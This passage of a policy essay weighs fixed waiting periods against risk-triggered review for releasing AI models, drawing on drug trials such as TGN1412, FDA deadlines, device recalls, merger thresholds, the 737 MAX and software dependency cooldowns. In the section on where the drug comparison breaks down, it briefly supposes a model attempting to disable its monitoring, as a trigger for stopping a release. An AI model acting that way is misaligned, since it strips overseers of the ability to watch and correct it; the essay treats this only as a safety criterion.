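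A developer could publish a summary and give the full report only to vetted evaluators and the regulator, whom the public would have to trust. The regulator should decide what stays secret, because the developer might hide embarrassing results along with dangerous ones.

The APA deals with secrecy more crudely, by exempting military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment. In 2026 the government tried to use the foreign affairs exemption for a rule on immigration appeals, but a federal court rejected this because the same argument would have covered almost any immigration rule. Officials could make a similar argument about almost any frontier model, since they all have some military use. A safer exception would let developers withhold particular technical details but still require them to answer the evaluator's objections before release.

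## Waiting rules in drug trials and drug approval

Drug regulation has three timing rules that are easy to confuse. In the United States, a company must usually wait 30 days after filing its plans before testing a new drug on people. In the first human trial, doctors should leave a gap between volunteers to see how one reacts before dosing the next. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also works to a deadline when it reviews the company's application to sell the drug.

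| Rule | Length | What happens in that time | If the reviewer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a US trial | 30 days, or less if the FDA agrees | The FDA reads the application | The trial may begin |
| Gap between first doses | Set in the trial plan | Doctors watch the volunteer who has had the drug | Does not apply |
| Deadline for approving a drug | Six months or ten months for most of the period since 1997 | The FDA reviews the trial results | The drug stays off the market |

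### Thirty days before a trial

In its application, the company describes how it makes the drug, what the drug did to animals and how the trial will work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can let the trial start sooner. FindLaw's 2026 copy of the regulation has the same wording. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running.

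In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the 30 days. The most common reasons concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacturing, followed by trial design and then animal results. More than half of the held applications became active within a year, so a hold usually led to a correction rather than the end of the project. The rate was similar for cancer drugs. Of 956 products that companies submitted from 2014 to 2017, the FDA put 75 on hold, two-thirds of them before the first trial had begun.

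For every application the FDA put on hold, about ten others waited and were not put on hold. These figures show that reviewers can find serious faults in a month if they have a complete file, enough staff and the power to stop the trial. They don't show how many of the 125 trials would have hurt someone, or how many dangerous trials went ahead.

A month is still a short time for a review. Responding to companies that wanted more protection against holds, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* acknowledges that the process gives reviewers "little time to decide". One commenter proposed that a hold should take effect only after the company had used up all its appeals, except where volunteers' safety and rights were at stake. A similar rule for AI would make a hold nearly useless, because a developer could appeal on day 29 and release the model on day 30.

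Nobody takes the drug during the 30-day wait, so reviewers can learn only what they can work out from the file. Reviewers of an AI model could learn more, because they can run the model during the wait.

### TGN1412 and the gap between volunteers

In March 2006, TGN1412, a drug that had passed its review, put six healthy men in intensive care in London. The company TeGenero hoped the drug, an antibody, would treat autoimmune diseases and a cancer of the immune system. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had proved safe in animals (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

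The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reconstructs the timetable. Six men got the drug and two got a placebo. The first infusion of the drug began at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, about 12 minutes apart on average. Symptoms began one to two hours after the infusions. By midnight all six men were in hospital with a cytokine storm, an extreme immune reaction that damages the body's own organs. All six survived. Attarwala reports that the first man was already showing symptoms when staff infused the sixth.

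If the doctors had given the drug to one man and watched him for two hours, they would probably have spared the other five.

An immunologist writing on TeGenero's notepaper had told the ethics committee that the risk of the reaction was "low", though not zero. The medical assessor at the British drug regulator, the MHRA, did not question the short gaps between doses. According to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, the MHRA later said that "apparently adequate pre-clinical testing" had failed to predict the effect. The regulator took about a month to approve the trial and missed the danger, which would have become clear from watching one volunteer for two hours.

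This is probably the best case in drug regulation for a wait that applies regardless of the first assessment's result. The assessment was wrong, the wait would have been short, and someone would have been collecting evidence during it.

The government's expert group recommended giving new agents to volunteers one after another, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. This advice covered only first human trials, but the group also wanted extra care when a potentially high-risk medicine reaches a distinct new population, according to Applied Clinical Trials. An AI model goes through a similar change when it moves from a company's own engineers to the public, who will use it for different things.

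The Royal Statistical Society wanted a gap between dosing one volunteer and the next, unless someone had argued that the risk was low enough to dose people simultaneously. That exception is dangerous, because TeGenero's expert had already called the risk of its drug, TGN1412, low. The society limited the exception by recommending a precautionary design for the first human trial of any monoclonal antibody (the type of drug TGN1412 was) and of any drug that is the first of its class, however low the company thinks the risk is.

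The gap also has to come after someone has taken the drug. In the TGN1412 trial, one of the first four volunteers was due to get a placebo. If he had randomly been placed first, watching him for two hours would have revealed nothing about the drug.

### What a short gap misses

Dosing one person first works well for detecting a reaction that is fast and affects nearly everyone, as TGN1412's did. If a reaction affects one person in 100, the first volunteer has only a 1% chance of showing it. A slow reaction, even a common one, can appear after the other volunteers have already been dosed.

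Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, is the standard example of a drug whose harm appears slowly. According to Attarwala, animals given a hundred times the human dose had no toxic reactions. A pilot study then treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first found no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage, and five of them died. A 30-day observation period would have ended about two months before the first patient's liver began to fail.

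The length of a wait should depend on how long faults take to appear, which is hard to know for a new kind of drug and harder for a new kind of AI model. The 14-day wait Anthropic chose for its own research, for example, would be long enough to catch a fault that shows up in ordinary coding work within a week, but would do little to catch one that appears only after months of use.

The reforms after 2006 did not prevent every disaster. According to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, European regulators issued a guideline on first trials in humans in 2007 and revised it after a volunteer died in a trial in Rennes, France, in 2016.

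Better tests can sometimes replace a wait. Mayor reports in *Researchers refine in vitro test that will reduce the risk* that British researchers later developed a laboratory test that could have predicted the reaction to TGN1412. But they developed it because of the disaster, whereas a gap between volunteers would have protected the later ones even though no one yet knew what to test for.

### The rush before a deadline

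A deadline for the reviewer is meant to speed up decisions, which is almost the opposite of a waiting period's purpose. Patients and drug companies complained in the 1980s and early 1990s that the FDA was too slow, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications on time. A late decision does not put the drug on the market, but the agency could lose its fees if too many decisions were late.

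The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs that the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and it became much less likely after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the deadline was 12 months until 1997 and ten months afterwards. The peak moved from month 12 to month ten, which is hard to explain by anything except the change in deadline.

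It is much less clear whether the rush made drugs less safe. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American label. The FDA could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

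Carpenter corrected the figures that July to 15% and 5%, which cut the ratio between the two groups from nearly five to three. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch". Four or five missing warnings matter a lot because there were so few cases. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 of the 88 drugs in the deadline group and 11 of the 226 in the other.

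The two sides apparently disagreed even about which drugs were close to a deadline. An FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs get approved at or just before the deadline, but only 28% did in Carpenter's data.

The 2012 study re-examined the question with 337 drugs and more statistical controls. It estimated that the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high. Both estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors that imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.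 Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending his own agency's record, though that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* summarizes a later study that again found a link between deadlines and safety problems. Treatments approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events after approval as the others (range 1.2 to 3.1). But treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as the rest, which suggests that speed alone was not the problem.

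A likely explanation is that drugs that are easy to review get through early and difficult ones take until the deadline. The difficult drugs might then have more safety problems even if nobody rushed. The rush may do some harm as well. Carpenter and colleagues point to the last stage of a review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the safety label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they lacked time for this work. Drugs under the deadlines were also less likely to go to an advisory committee.

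Even the FDA says that approvals cluster at the deadline, so the dispute doesn't cast doubt on the rush itself. The effect on safety is plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

### December approvals

Reviewers can also rush to meet deadlines that no law sets. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening reactions and death.

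NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) looked for signs that reviewers leave the hardest drugs until last and found none. It estimates that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 extra deaths a year. That range is very wide, and it holds only if the rush caused those deaths.

The FDA replied that almost 40% of its approvals came in December from the 1980s to 1992, but that approvals have been spread more evenly since. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* gives the agency's recent December share for entirely new drugs as about 12%, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. If the FDA is right, the formal deadlines may have reduced the December rush, because each application has its own date. Lawmakers who want deadlines for AI testing should therefore count from each developer's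 filing rather than require every test to be finished by the end of the year.

Cohen and colleagues also suggest a remedy close to a fixed wait. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved in busy periods would get another review before the final go-ahead. Drugs would be selected based on how crowded the calendar was rather than how dangerous they look. An AI rule could add 14 days whenever a tester clears a model in the last three days before a deadline. That would catch some hurried mistakes without requiring the tester to admit to hurrying.

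A minimum wait can create deadline pressure too, because testers have to object before the model is released automatically. The FDA can relieve that pressure by imposing a hold. A tester for AI models would need a similar power, perhaps to extend the wait once, by ten days, with published reasons.

### What delay costs patients

Delaying a drug that works also kills people. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the deadlines helped cut the average review from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. Getting it to patients 14 months sooner would save nearly 1,200 lives, and a 30-day delay would result in about 82 deaths. For that drug, faster approval would be well worth a slightly higher risk of a rushed label. Carpenter and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the deadlines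 may have done more good than harm overall.

The Mercatus Center adds that companies develop fewer drugs when approval is slow and expensive, a less visible harm. Some of the delay may be avoidable. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* compared 12 FDA review divisions on nearly 200 products from 2004 to 2012 and found wide variation in performance. The divisions deal with different diseases, though, so the slower ones may have had harder work.

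Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS advocate who had asked for faster access to drugs but later said of the FDA's acceleration, "We have arrived in hell", because toxic drugs had reached patients without good evidence that they worked.

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers meant to cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. It will take years to learn whether those reviews were good enough. In the study that PCOM Library summarizes, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, so the absence of safety events by the end of 2026 would be very weak evidence that the reviews were adequate.

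The harm from delay depends on what people can use in the meantime. The FDA gives its shorter deadline to drugs that treat a condition no existing drug treats well, or that significantly improve on existing drugs. A patient with no other treatment may die during the wait, whereas most users of a delayed AI model still have the previous one. They lose only the improvement, which matters more to people defending computer systems than to someone drafting emails.

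Copying the FDA's priority rule for AI would be a mistake. It would give the shortest reviews to the models that improve most on their predecessors, and those are also the models whose dangers people understand least.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The wait between dosing one volunteer and the next is the part of drug regulation most worth copying. A developer could give a model to a few hundred monitored users, wait, and then widen access if nothing serious happens. But a drug trial has several advantages that this kind of staged release would lack.

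Evidence accumulates in a drug trial because the molecule stays the same from the first volunteer to the hundredth. An AI developer, however, may update a model every week, so results from week one may no longer apply in week four unless the rule bars changes to the model during the wait.

Doctors also know roughly what to measure, so they can decide before a trial that a certain rise in liver enzymes will stop it. AI testers have no agreed equivalent for loss of control, as Khan pointed out about OpenAI's blueprint. Without a stopping rule set in advance, a developer that sees something worrying on day 12 can decide afterwards that it was not serious. The Royal Statistical Society found a milder version of this problem in drug trials and recommended that trial plans give "safety" a working definition before anyone takes the drug. A developer could do the same by committing, for example,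 to stop if monitors confirm even one attempt by the model to disable its monitoring.

Early users of a model may also be a poor guide to later ones. Testing TGN1412 on six healthy men was enough to reveal its effects on humans because their immune systems shared the relevant features, but a few hundred vetted companies won't show what a criminal will do with a model, since none of them is trying to commit a crime. Staged access is therefore better suited to finding faults in the model's own behaviour than to finding misuse. The developer would have to hire people to attack the safeguards during the wait to find misuse.

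Finally, a volunteer in a drug trial has agreed to take the risk, whereas the outsiders whom a model might harm have not.

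## Medical devices, mergers and the 737 MAX: review that depends on a first judgement of stakes

The FDA reviews every new drug before sale, but it first sorts medical devices by risk and gives most of them a much lighter check. Merger and aircraft regulators also look most closely at the cases that seem most important. All three fields use a form of triggered review, the main alternative to a fixed wait, and in all three, researchers or investigators have examined what regulators let through on a first judgement of the stakes.

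### Devices that resemble older devices

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors carry minimal risk and usually need no formal testing, powered wheelchairs carry moderate risk, and implantable pacemakers carry high risk. To sell a high-risk device, a company normally needs premarket approval, which requires a clinical trial showing that the device is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA allows itself up to 180 days to review the evidence and usually takes longer, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA Approval Process*.

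Moderate-risk devices usually go through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show only that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For example, the maker of a new bone screw might compare it with an older screw on a test bench and never try it on patients. If the older screw has a fault that nobody has noticed, the new one may share it.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, looked at 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k) clearance and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Another eight had been exempt from review.

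*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a systematic review, reports that 13 of the 80 were in the high-risk class. The FDA had rated these devices correctly, but the rating didn't help because the FDA still let them take the easier path. It cleared 228 high-risk submissions this way between 2003 and 2007.

### What the recall figures can show

Nearly all devices take the lighter path, so they would account for most recalls even if they were safer than average. The 71% is therefore not strong evidence against that path. A fair comparison would use the number of recalls per device on each path.

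*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) tracked every device that came through either path from 2008 to 2017, with follow-up to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a recall of the gravest kind | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

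After allowing for time on the market, they found that the risk of a recall was 2.7 times as high for devices with premarket approval, and the risk of the most serious kind of recall was 7.3 times as high. The rates are higher because the FDA sends the riskiest devices to premarket approval and more often watches them closely afterwards. The figures suggest that the FDA's classes sort devices by risk, but they don't show how many faults a full review would have caught in the devices that never got one.

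Even the ratio of 7.3 depends on how researchers count devices. Dubin and colleagues counted a new device each time a company got a new clearance for a significant change to a 510(k) device, but not when a company filed a supplement to change a device with premarket approval. This makes the recall rate for premarket approval look higher. An earlier study, which probably counted supplements, had nearly 6,000 approved devices instead of 310. It put their risk of the most serious kind of recall at 0.45% and concluded that 510(k) devices were the riskier group. Researchers therefore haven't settled which path has the higher recall rate per device, and the answer depends mostly on what they count as a device.

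The table lists 232 devices with the most serious kind of recall, and the FDA gave 216 of them the lighter 510(k) review. If all 232 deserved the full review, the FDA's first judgement missed 93% of them. Yet a 510(k) device had less than a 1% chance of such a recall. The lighter review accounted for most of these recalls because it covered 28,000 devices, while the full review covered only 310. A first judgement can therefore be right about which group is riskier and still miss most of the dangerous cases.

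The 93% overstates the failure, since a full review would not have caught every fault. Clinical trials are often too small to reveal a rare malfunction. Recall rates also vary widely among 510(k) devices. In Dubin's data, companies recalled 16.1% of 510(k) radiology devices but only 2.6% of physical medicine devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*, which covers clearances up to 2023, found a rate of 6.2% for plastic surgery devices and 11.4% for the rest. The FDA could probably find more faults by looking harder at the specialties with the highest recall rates than by treating all 510(k) devices alike.

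A short fixed wait would reveal few problems with medical devices. About 12.6% of 510(k) devices were recalled within nine years. If those recalls were spread evenly over that period, fewer than 1% of them would fall in the first 30 days, and even those would depend on patients using the device during the wait.

### Mergers below the size threshold

Before 1976, American companies often bought their rivals quietly, hoping the two businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time the authorities noticed, as Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* explains. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of a large merger and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. The agencies can end the wait early or extend it by demanding more documents, but they have to go to court to block the deal.

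The Act therefore combines a fixed wait with triggered review. Apart from some exemptions, every deal above a set size has to wait, whether the companies are close rivals or sell unrelated products. The agencies carry out the long investigation only for deals that worry them.

Small deals are exempt from both. The reasoning, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024), is that they seldom harm competition, so exempting them saves money and time. The agencies also have limited staff. The Federal Trade Commission raises the threshold every year, and *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) reports that the vast majority of deals now go unreviewed.

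In 2001 the minimum size for reporting a deal rose from $15 million to $50 million, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. If a chain of clinics was being bought for $20 million by its only local rival, the companies would have had to report the deal and wait in 2000, but could have completed it without doing either in 2002, even though it would have been just as bad for patients.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the jump as a natural experiment. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. So the exemption encouraged new harmful deals, in addition to letting through those that companies were already planning.

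*New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) objects that counting mergers doesn't show that they hurt anyone. This is a fair criticism of the 2019 study, since two small competitors may merge to cut costs. Later research on dialysis clinics partly answers it, finding that exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse. Reporting every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost about $10 million and brought benefits of roughly $2 billion. Dialysis may be an extreme case, though, because patients need treatment close to home, so even a cheap deal can create a local monopoly.

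This evidence does not clearly favor fixed waits over triggered review. The newly exempt companies no longer had to wait or tell the agencies about their deals, and the loss of notice probably mattered more, because officials can't investigate a merger that nobody has reported. The rule that failed was also part of a fixed-wait system, since it determined which mergers had to wait. An AI law that applied only above a certain amount of training compute could fail in the same way if developers trained models just below the line.

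The dialysis figures suggest that separating the notice from the wait would be a partial remedy and add little burden. Lawmakers could require a short filing for models well below the size at which a wait applies, and let the regulator call in any that look worrying for review.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one.

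On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rating brings stricter safety requirements. Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, traced this rating to an assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly.

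Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, the failure most likely to cause that movement. A faulty sensor would also have made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one problem to solve, while those on the Lion Air flight had several at once.

The rating also affected how closely the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed MCAS. Boeing did not classify the system as safety-critical, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote, concludes that such a classification would have attracted greater scrutiny. This is a serious weakness of triggered review, because a low rating keeps away the reviewers who might have noticed that it was too low.

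### A rating that fell behind the design

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests it extended the software to low speeds and made it more powerful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, gives the most detailed account. Boeing's safety analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only high-speed settings. Revision D added low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C.

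This is compatible with the NTSB's account that pilots tried the low-speed change in a simulator and Boeing left the rating as it was. Boeing checked the rating again without updating the formal analysis, and a second simulator session could not reveal a sensor problem if the test still left the sensor out.

The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but the engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not, and recommended letting Boeing approve the system itself, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737 MAX certification and FAA missed it*. The FAA had at first kept that approval for itself and handed it to Boeing late in the process. FAA engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash, as Insurance Journal (2020) reports. By then airlines had been flying the plane for 17 months, and they kept flying it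 for more than four months after the crash while Boeing worked on a repair.

A fixed wait of an extra 30 days before the plane entered service would almost certainly have changed nothing, because the FAA had already spent nearly five years on the certification and the fault appeared only when a sensor failed. The panel believes that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That is easier to say after two crashes, but the weakness was not subtle, since a single bad sensor could trigger the software repeatedly.

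### Three causes of a wrong first judgement

These cases involve three different causes of error: a crude proxy, an interested assessor, and a product that changed after its assessment.

A crude proxy can produce a bad result even if everybody is honest and competent. The price of a chain of clinics is a poor guide to how much competition it faces, and a new bone screw may be unsafe even if it resembles an old one. More reviewers wouldn't help with the clinics, because the rule exempts those deals from review. Lawmakers need a better measure, or a way to call in cases that the measure wrongly excludes. A fixed waiting period has the same problem, since it also needs a rule for which AI models it covers.

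An assessor with a stake in the outcome gains from rating the stakes low. Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and its own staff did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The Boeing unit doing this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2021) concluded that the arrangement did not make Boeing's staff independent enough. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on them.

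This doesn't prove that Boeing rated MCAS low on purpose. Its engineers told the panel that they didn't consider the software new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. But an assessor with a stake in the result is more likely to accept a convenient argument without checking it. A better rating scale won't solve the problem if the same company applies it. A fixed wait helps because a developer cannot shorten a 30-day wait by rating its own model harmless. The developer could still let the 30 days pass without examining the model closely, so an independent assessor would be useful as well.

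The tanker argument also applied much better to Revision C, which used the tanker's high-speed settings, than to the software Boeing eventually installed. Even a perfect assessment goes out of date when the product changes. The panel recommended that manufacturers tell the FAA about every functional change as early as possible, "regardless of the preliminary functional hazard classification". This would add a content-neutral rule to a system of triggered review. The rule would not itself delay anything, but the FAA would learn about changes even when manufacturers rated their hazard as low.

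A fixed wait for AI models would need the same reporting duty. If a model gained the ability to run programs on day 20 and nobody reported it, the regulator couldn't decide whether to restart the wait.

Another gap in aircraft rules is that when a manufacturer updates an approved plane, the FAA reviews only the changes and the parts they affect. The 737 MAX had the same sensors as the previous model, so that review did not cover them, although MCAS now depended on them. The panel wanted reviewers to examine parts that affect a change as well. An AI company could create the same kind of problem by connecting an old, tested model to new tools, without altering the model.

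### What triggered review does well

Despite these failures, sorting cases by risk lets a regulator assign scarce reviewers to the cases where they are most likely to find a problem. In the period Dubin and colleagues studied, the FDA approved about 31 devices a year through premarket approval and cleared about 2,825 through the 510(k) path. If it divided the effort it now puts into premarket approvals evenly among all these devices, most of that effort would go to lower-risk devices such as wheelchairs, and a pacemaker would get about 1% of the attention it gets now.

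Merger control also works fairly well above the threshold. The dialysis research found that the agencies policed reported mergers effectively and cheaply. They could do so because the fixed wait gave them time to pick out the deals worth investigating.

Regulators have less need to ration reviewers for frontier AI. A regulator might see ten new models a year, not thousands, so it could perhaps review each one closely. If it does rely on triggered review, it should also check a random sample of the models that the first assessment passed. Fully reviewing a random 1% of 510(k) devices would add about 28 reviews a year, nearly doubling the number the FDA does now, but it would let the agency estimate how often its first judgement is wrong. With ten AI models a year, one random review would take little work, though it would reveal little in any single year. It would still give every developer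 a reason to take its own rating seriously, because none could be sure that a low rating would prevent a full review.

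## Delays before new software is installed or a blockchain vote takes effect

Since 2025, many programmers have waited a fixed time before installing new versions of the software they use. Most programs depend on packages, which are code that other people publish in a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). An attacker who steals a package author's login can publish a malicious version, and automated tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. A setting called a dependency cooldown stops a programmer's tools from installing any version published less than a set number of days ago, even if it looks harmless.

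Cooldowns work because malicious versions are usually taken down quickly. In September 2025 an attacker took over the npm account behind chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together get more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were online for roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. A programmer whose tools waited a day before installing new versions would not have installed them.

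### How many attacks a wait would have stopped

The software engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 by examining ten attacks. In eight of them, someone caught the malicious version in less than a week. In a passage quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), he concluded that a seven-day wait would have stopped most of the attacks and a 14-day wait all but one. He acknowledged that the sample was very small.

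*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen logins to publish malicious versions of software, 41 in total. The median version was online for 3.1 hours, and all those with a known removal time were taken down within two and a half days.

Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule that resembles triggered review. The package manager pnpm (a tool that finds and installs packages) can refuse a version whose proof of origin is weaker than an earlier version's.

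| Rule | Malicious versions stopped, out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Check on proof of origin | 17 |
| One-day wait | 36 |
| Seven-day wait | 40 |
| One-day wait plus the check | 41 |

This is a more direct comparison than the one between gun waits and background checks, because both rules were tested on the same 41 versions. The check did badly because it works only on packages whose earlier versions had proof of origin. In 15 of the 17 cases it caught, the attacker could have passed the check by adding proof. It also wrongly blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single genuine security fix from 2023.

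But it caught all five versions that outlasted the one-day wait, so the two rules together did better than either alone. GitHub's npm firewall now offers a similar combination and can block a package for being too new or for specific warning signs, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026).

Better screening might have been more effective than a waiting period. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues for examining each release for unusual behaviour instead of treating all new releases as equally suspicious. Sonatype sells that kind of screening, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion.

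All these figures leave out undiscovered attacks, which makes short waits look more effective than they are. The backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, went undetected for about five weeks. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found one malicious npm package that stayed online for 1,216 days. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had been publishing malicious packages since August 2023. GitHub accepts that a cooldown does little against a dormant backdoor.

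### How the setting spread

Several competing package managers added a dependency cooldown setting within about a year (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) describes Rust's version.

| Package manager | Language | When it added a wait |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm and Yarn | JavaScript | September 2025 |
| Bun | JavaScript | October 2025 |
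| uv | Python | December 2025 |
| pip | Python | January 2026, at first only with a fixed cut-off date |
| npm | JavaScript | February 2026 |
| Bundler | Ruby | June 2026 |
| Cargo | Rust | Announced in October 2026 |

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, has offered an optional cooldown since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects, or about 9%, had adopted it by April 2026. Dependabot has since made a three-day cooldown the default.

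Nearly two-thirds of the general delays that Tanaka and colleagues found were seven days. Projects may have chosen that length more by convention than by estimating the risk. Many added a cooldown after an automated warning from a security tool, and Nesbitt notes that one such tool flags any cooldown shorter than seven days.

The burden of waiting seems modest. In *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (2026), Jurković reports that a seven-day wait blocked 71 downloads at one company in 12 days. The ones Jurković checked were all ordinary releases. Programmers can usually keep using the previous version during the wait, and most users of a delayed AI model could do the same.

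A wait that depends on each user's settings can also fail without anyone noticing. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a programming tool, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old, although the project had set a seven-day cooldown. The version of pnpm, its package manager, was too old to recognise the setting, as Nesbitt explains in *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (2026).

### If everybody waits

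In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that people who wait rely on others to install a new version, get hacked and raise the alarm. Waiting may be sensible for one programmer, but it can't work as a rule for everybody. If everyone waits seven days, perhaps nobody discovers an attack until day seven.

In a forum thread that carlana opened about Paterson's essay, Woodruff accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says that security firms do the work of detecting malicious packages and earn money by doing it quickly. Attackers had recently compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to AI models. According to Woodruff, scanning firms found both attacks without depending on the users who were hacked.

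*One Detector Fits All* (2025) provides more evidence that scanners can find malicious code without waiting for victims. It describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day, the scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised only two false alarms, few enough for one person to check. Those figures don't show how many malicious packages it missed.

So the free-rider objection is weaker than it first appears, at least for software that scanners can read. Insanitybit raises the harder problem that attackers would adapt if waiting became normal, for example by writing code that does nothing for its first eight days. The delay would hide the attack from users, though a scanner might still recognise the code.

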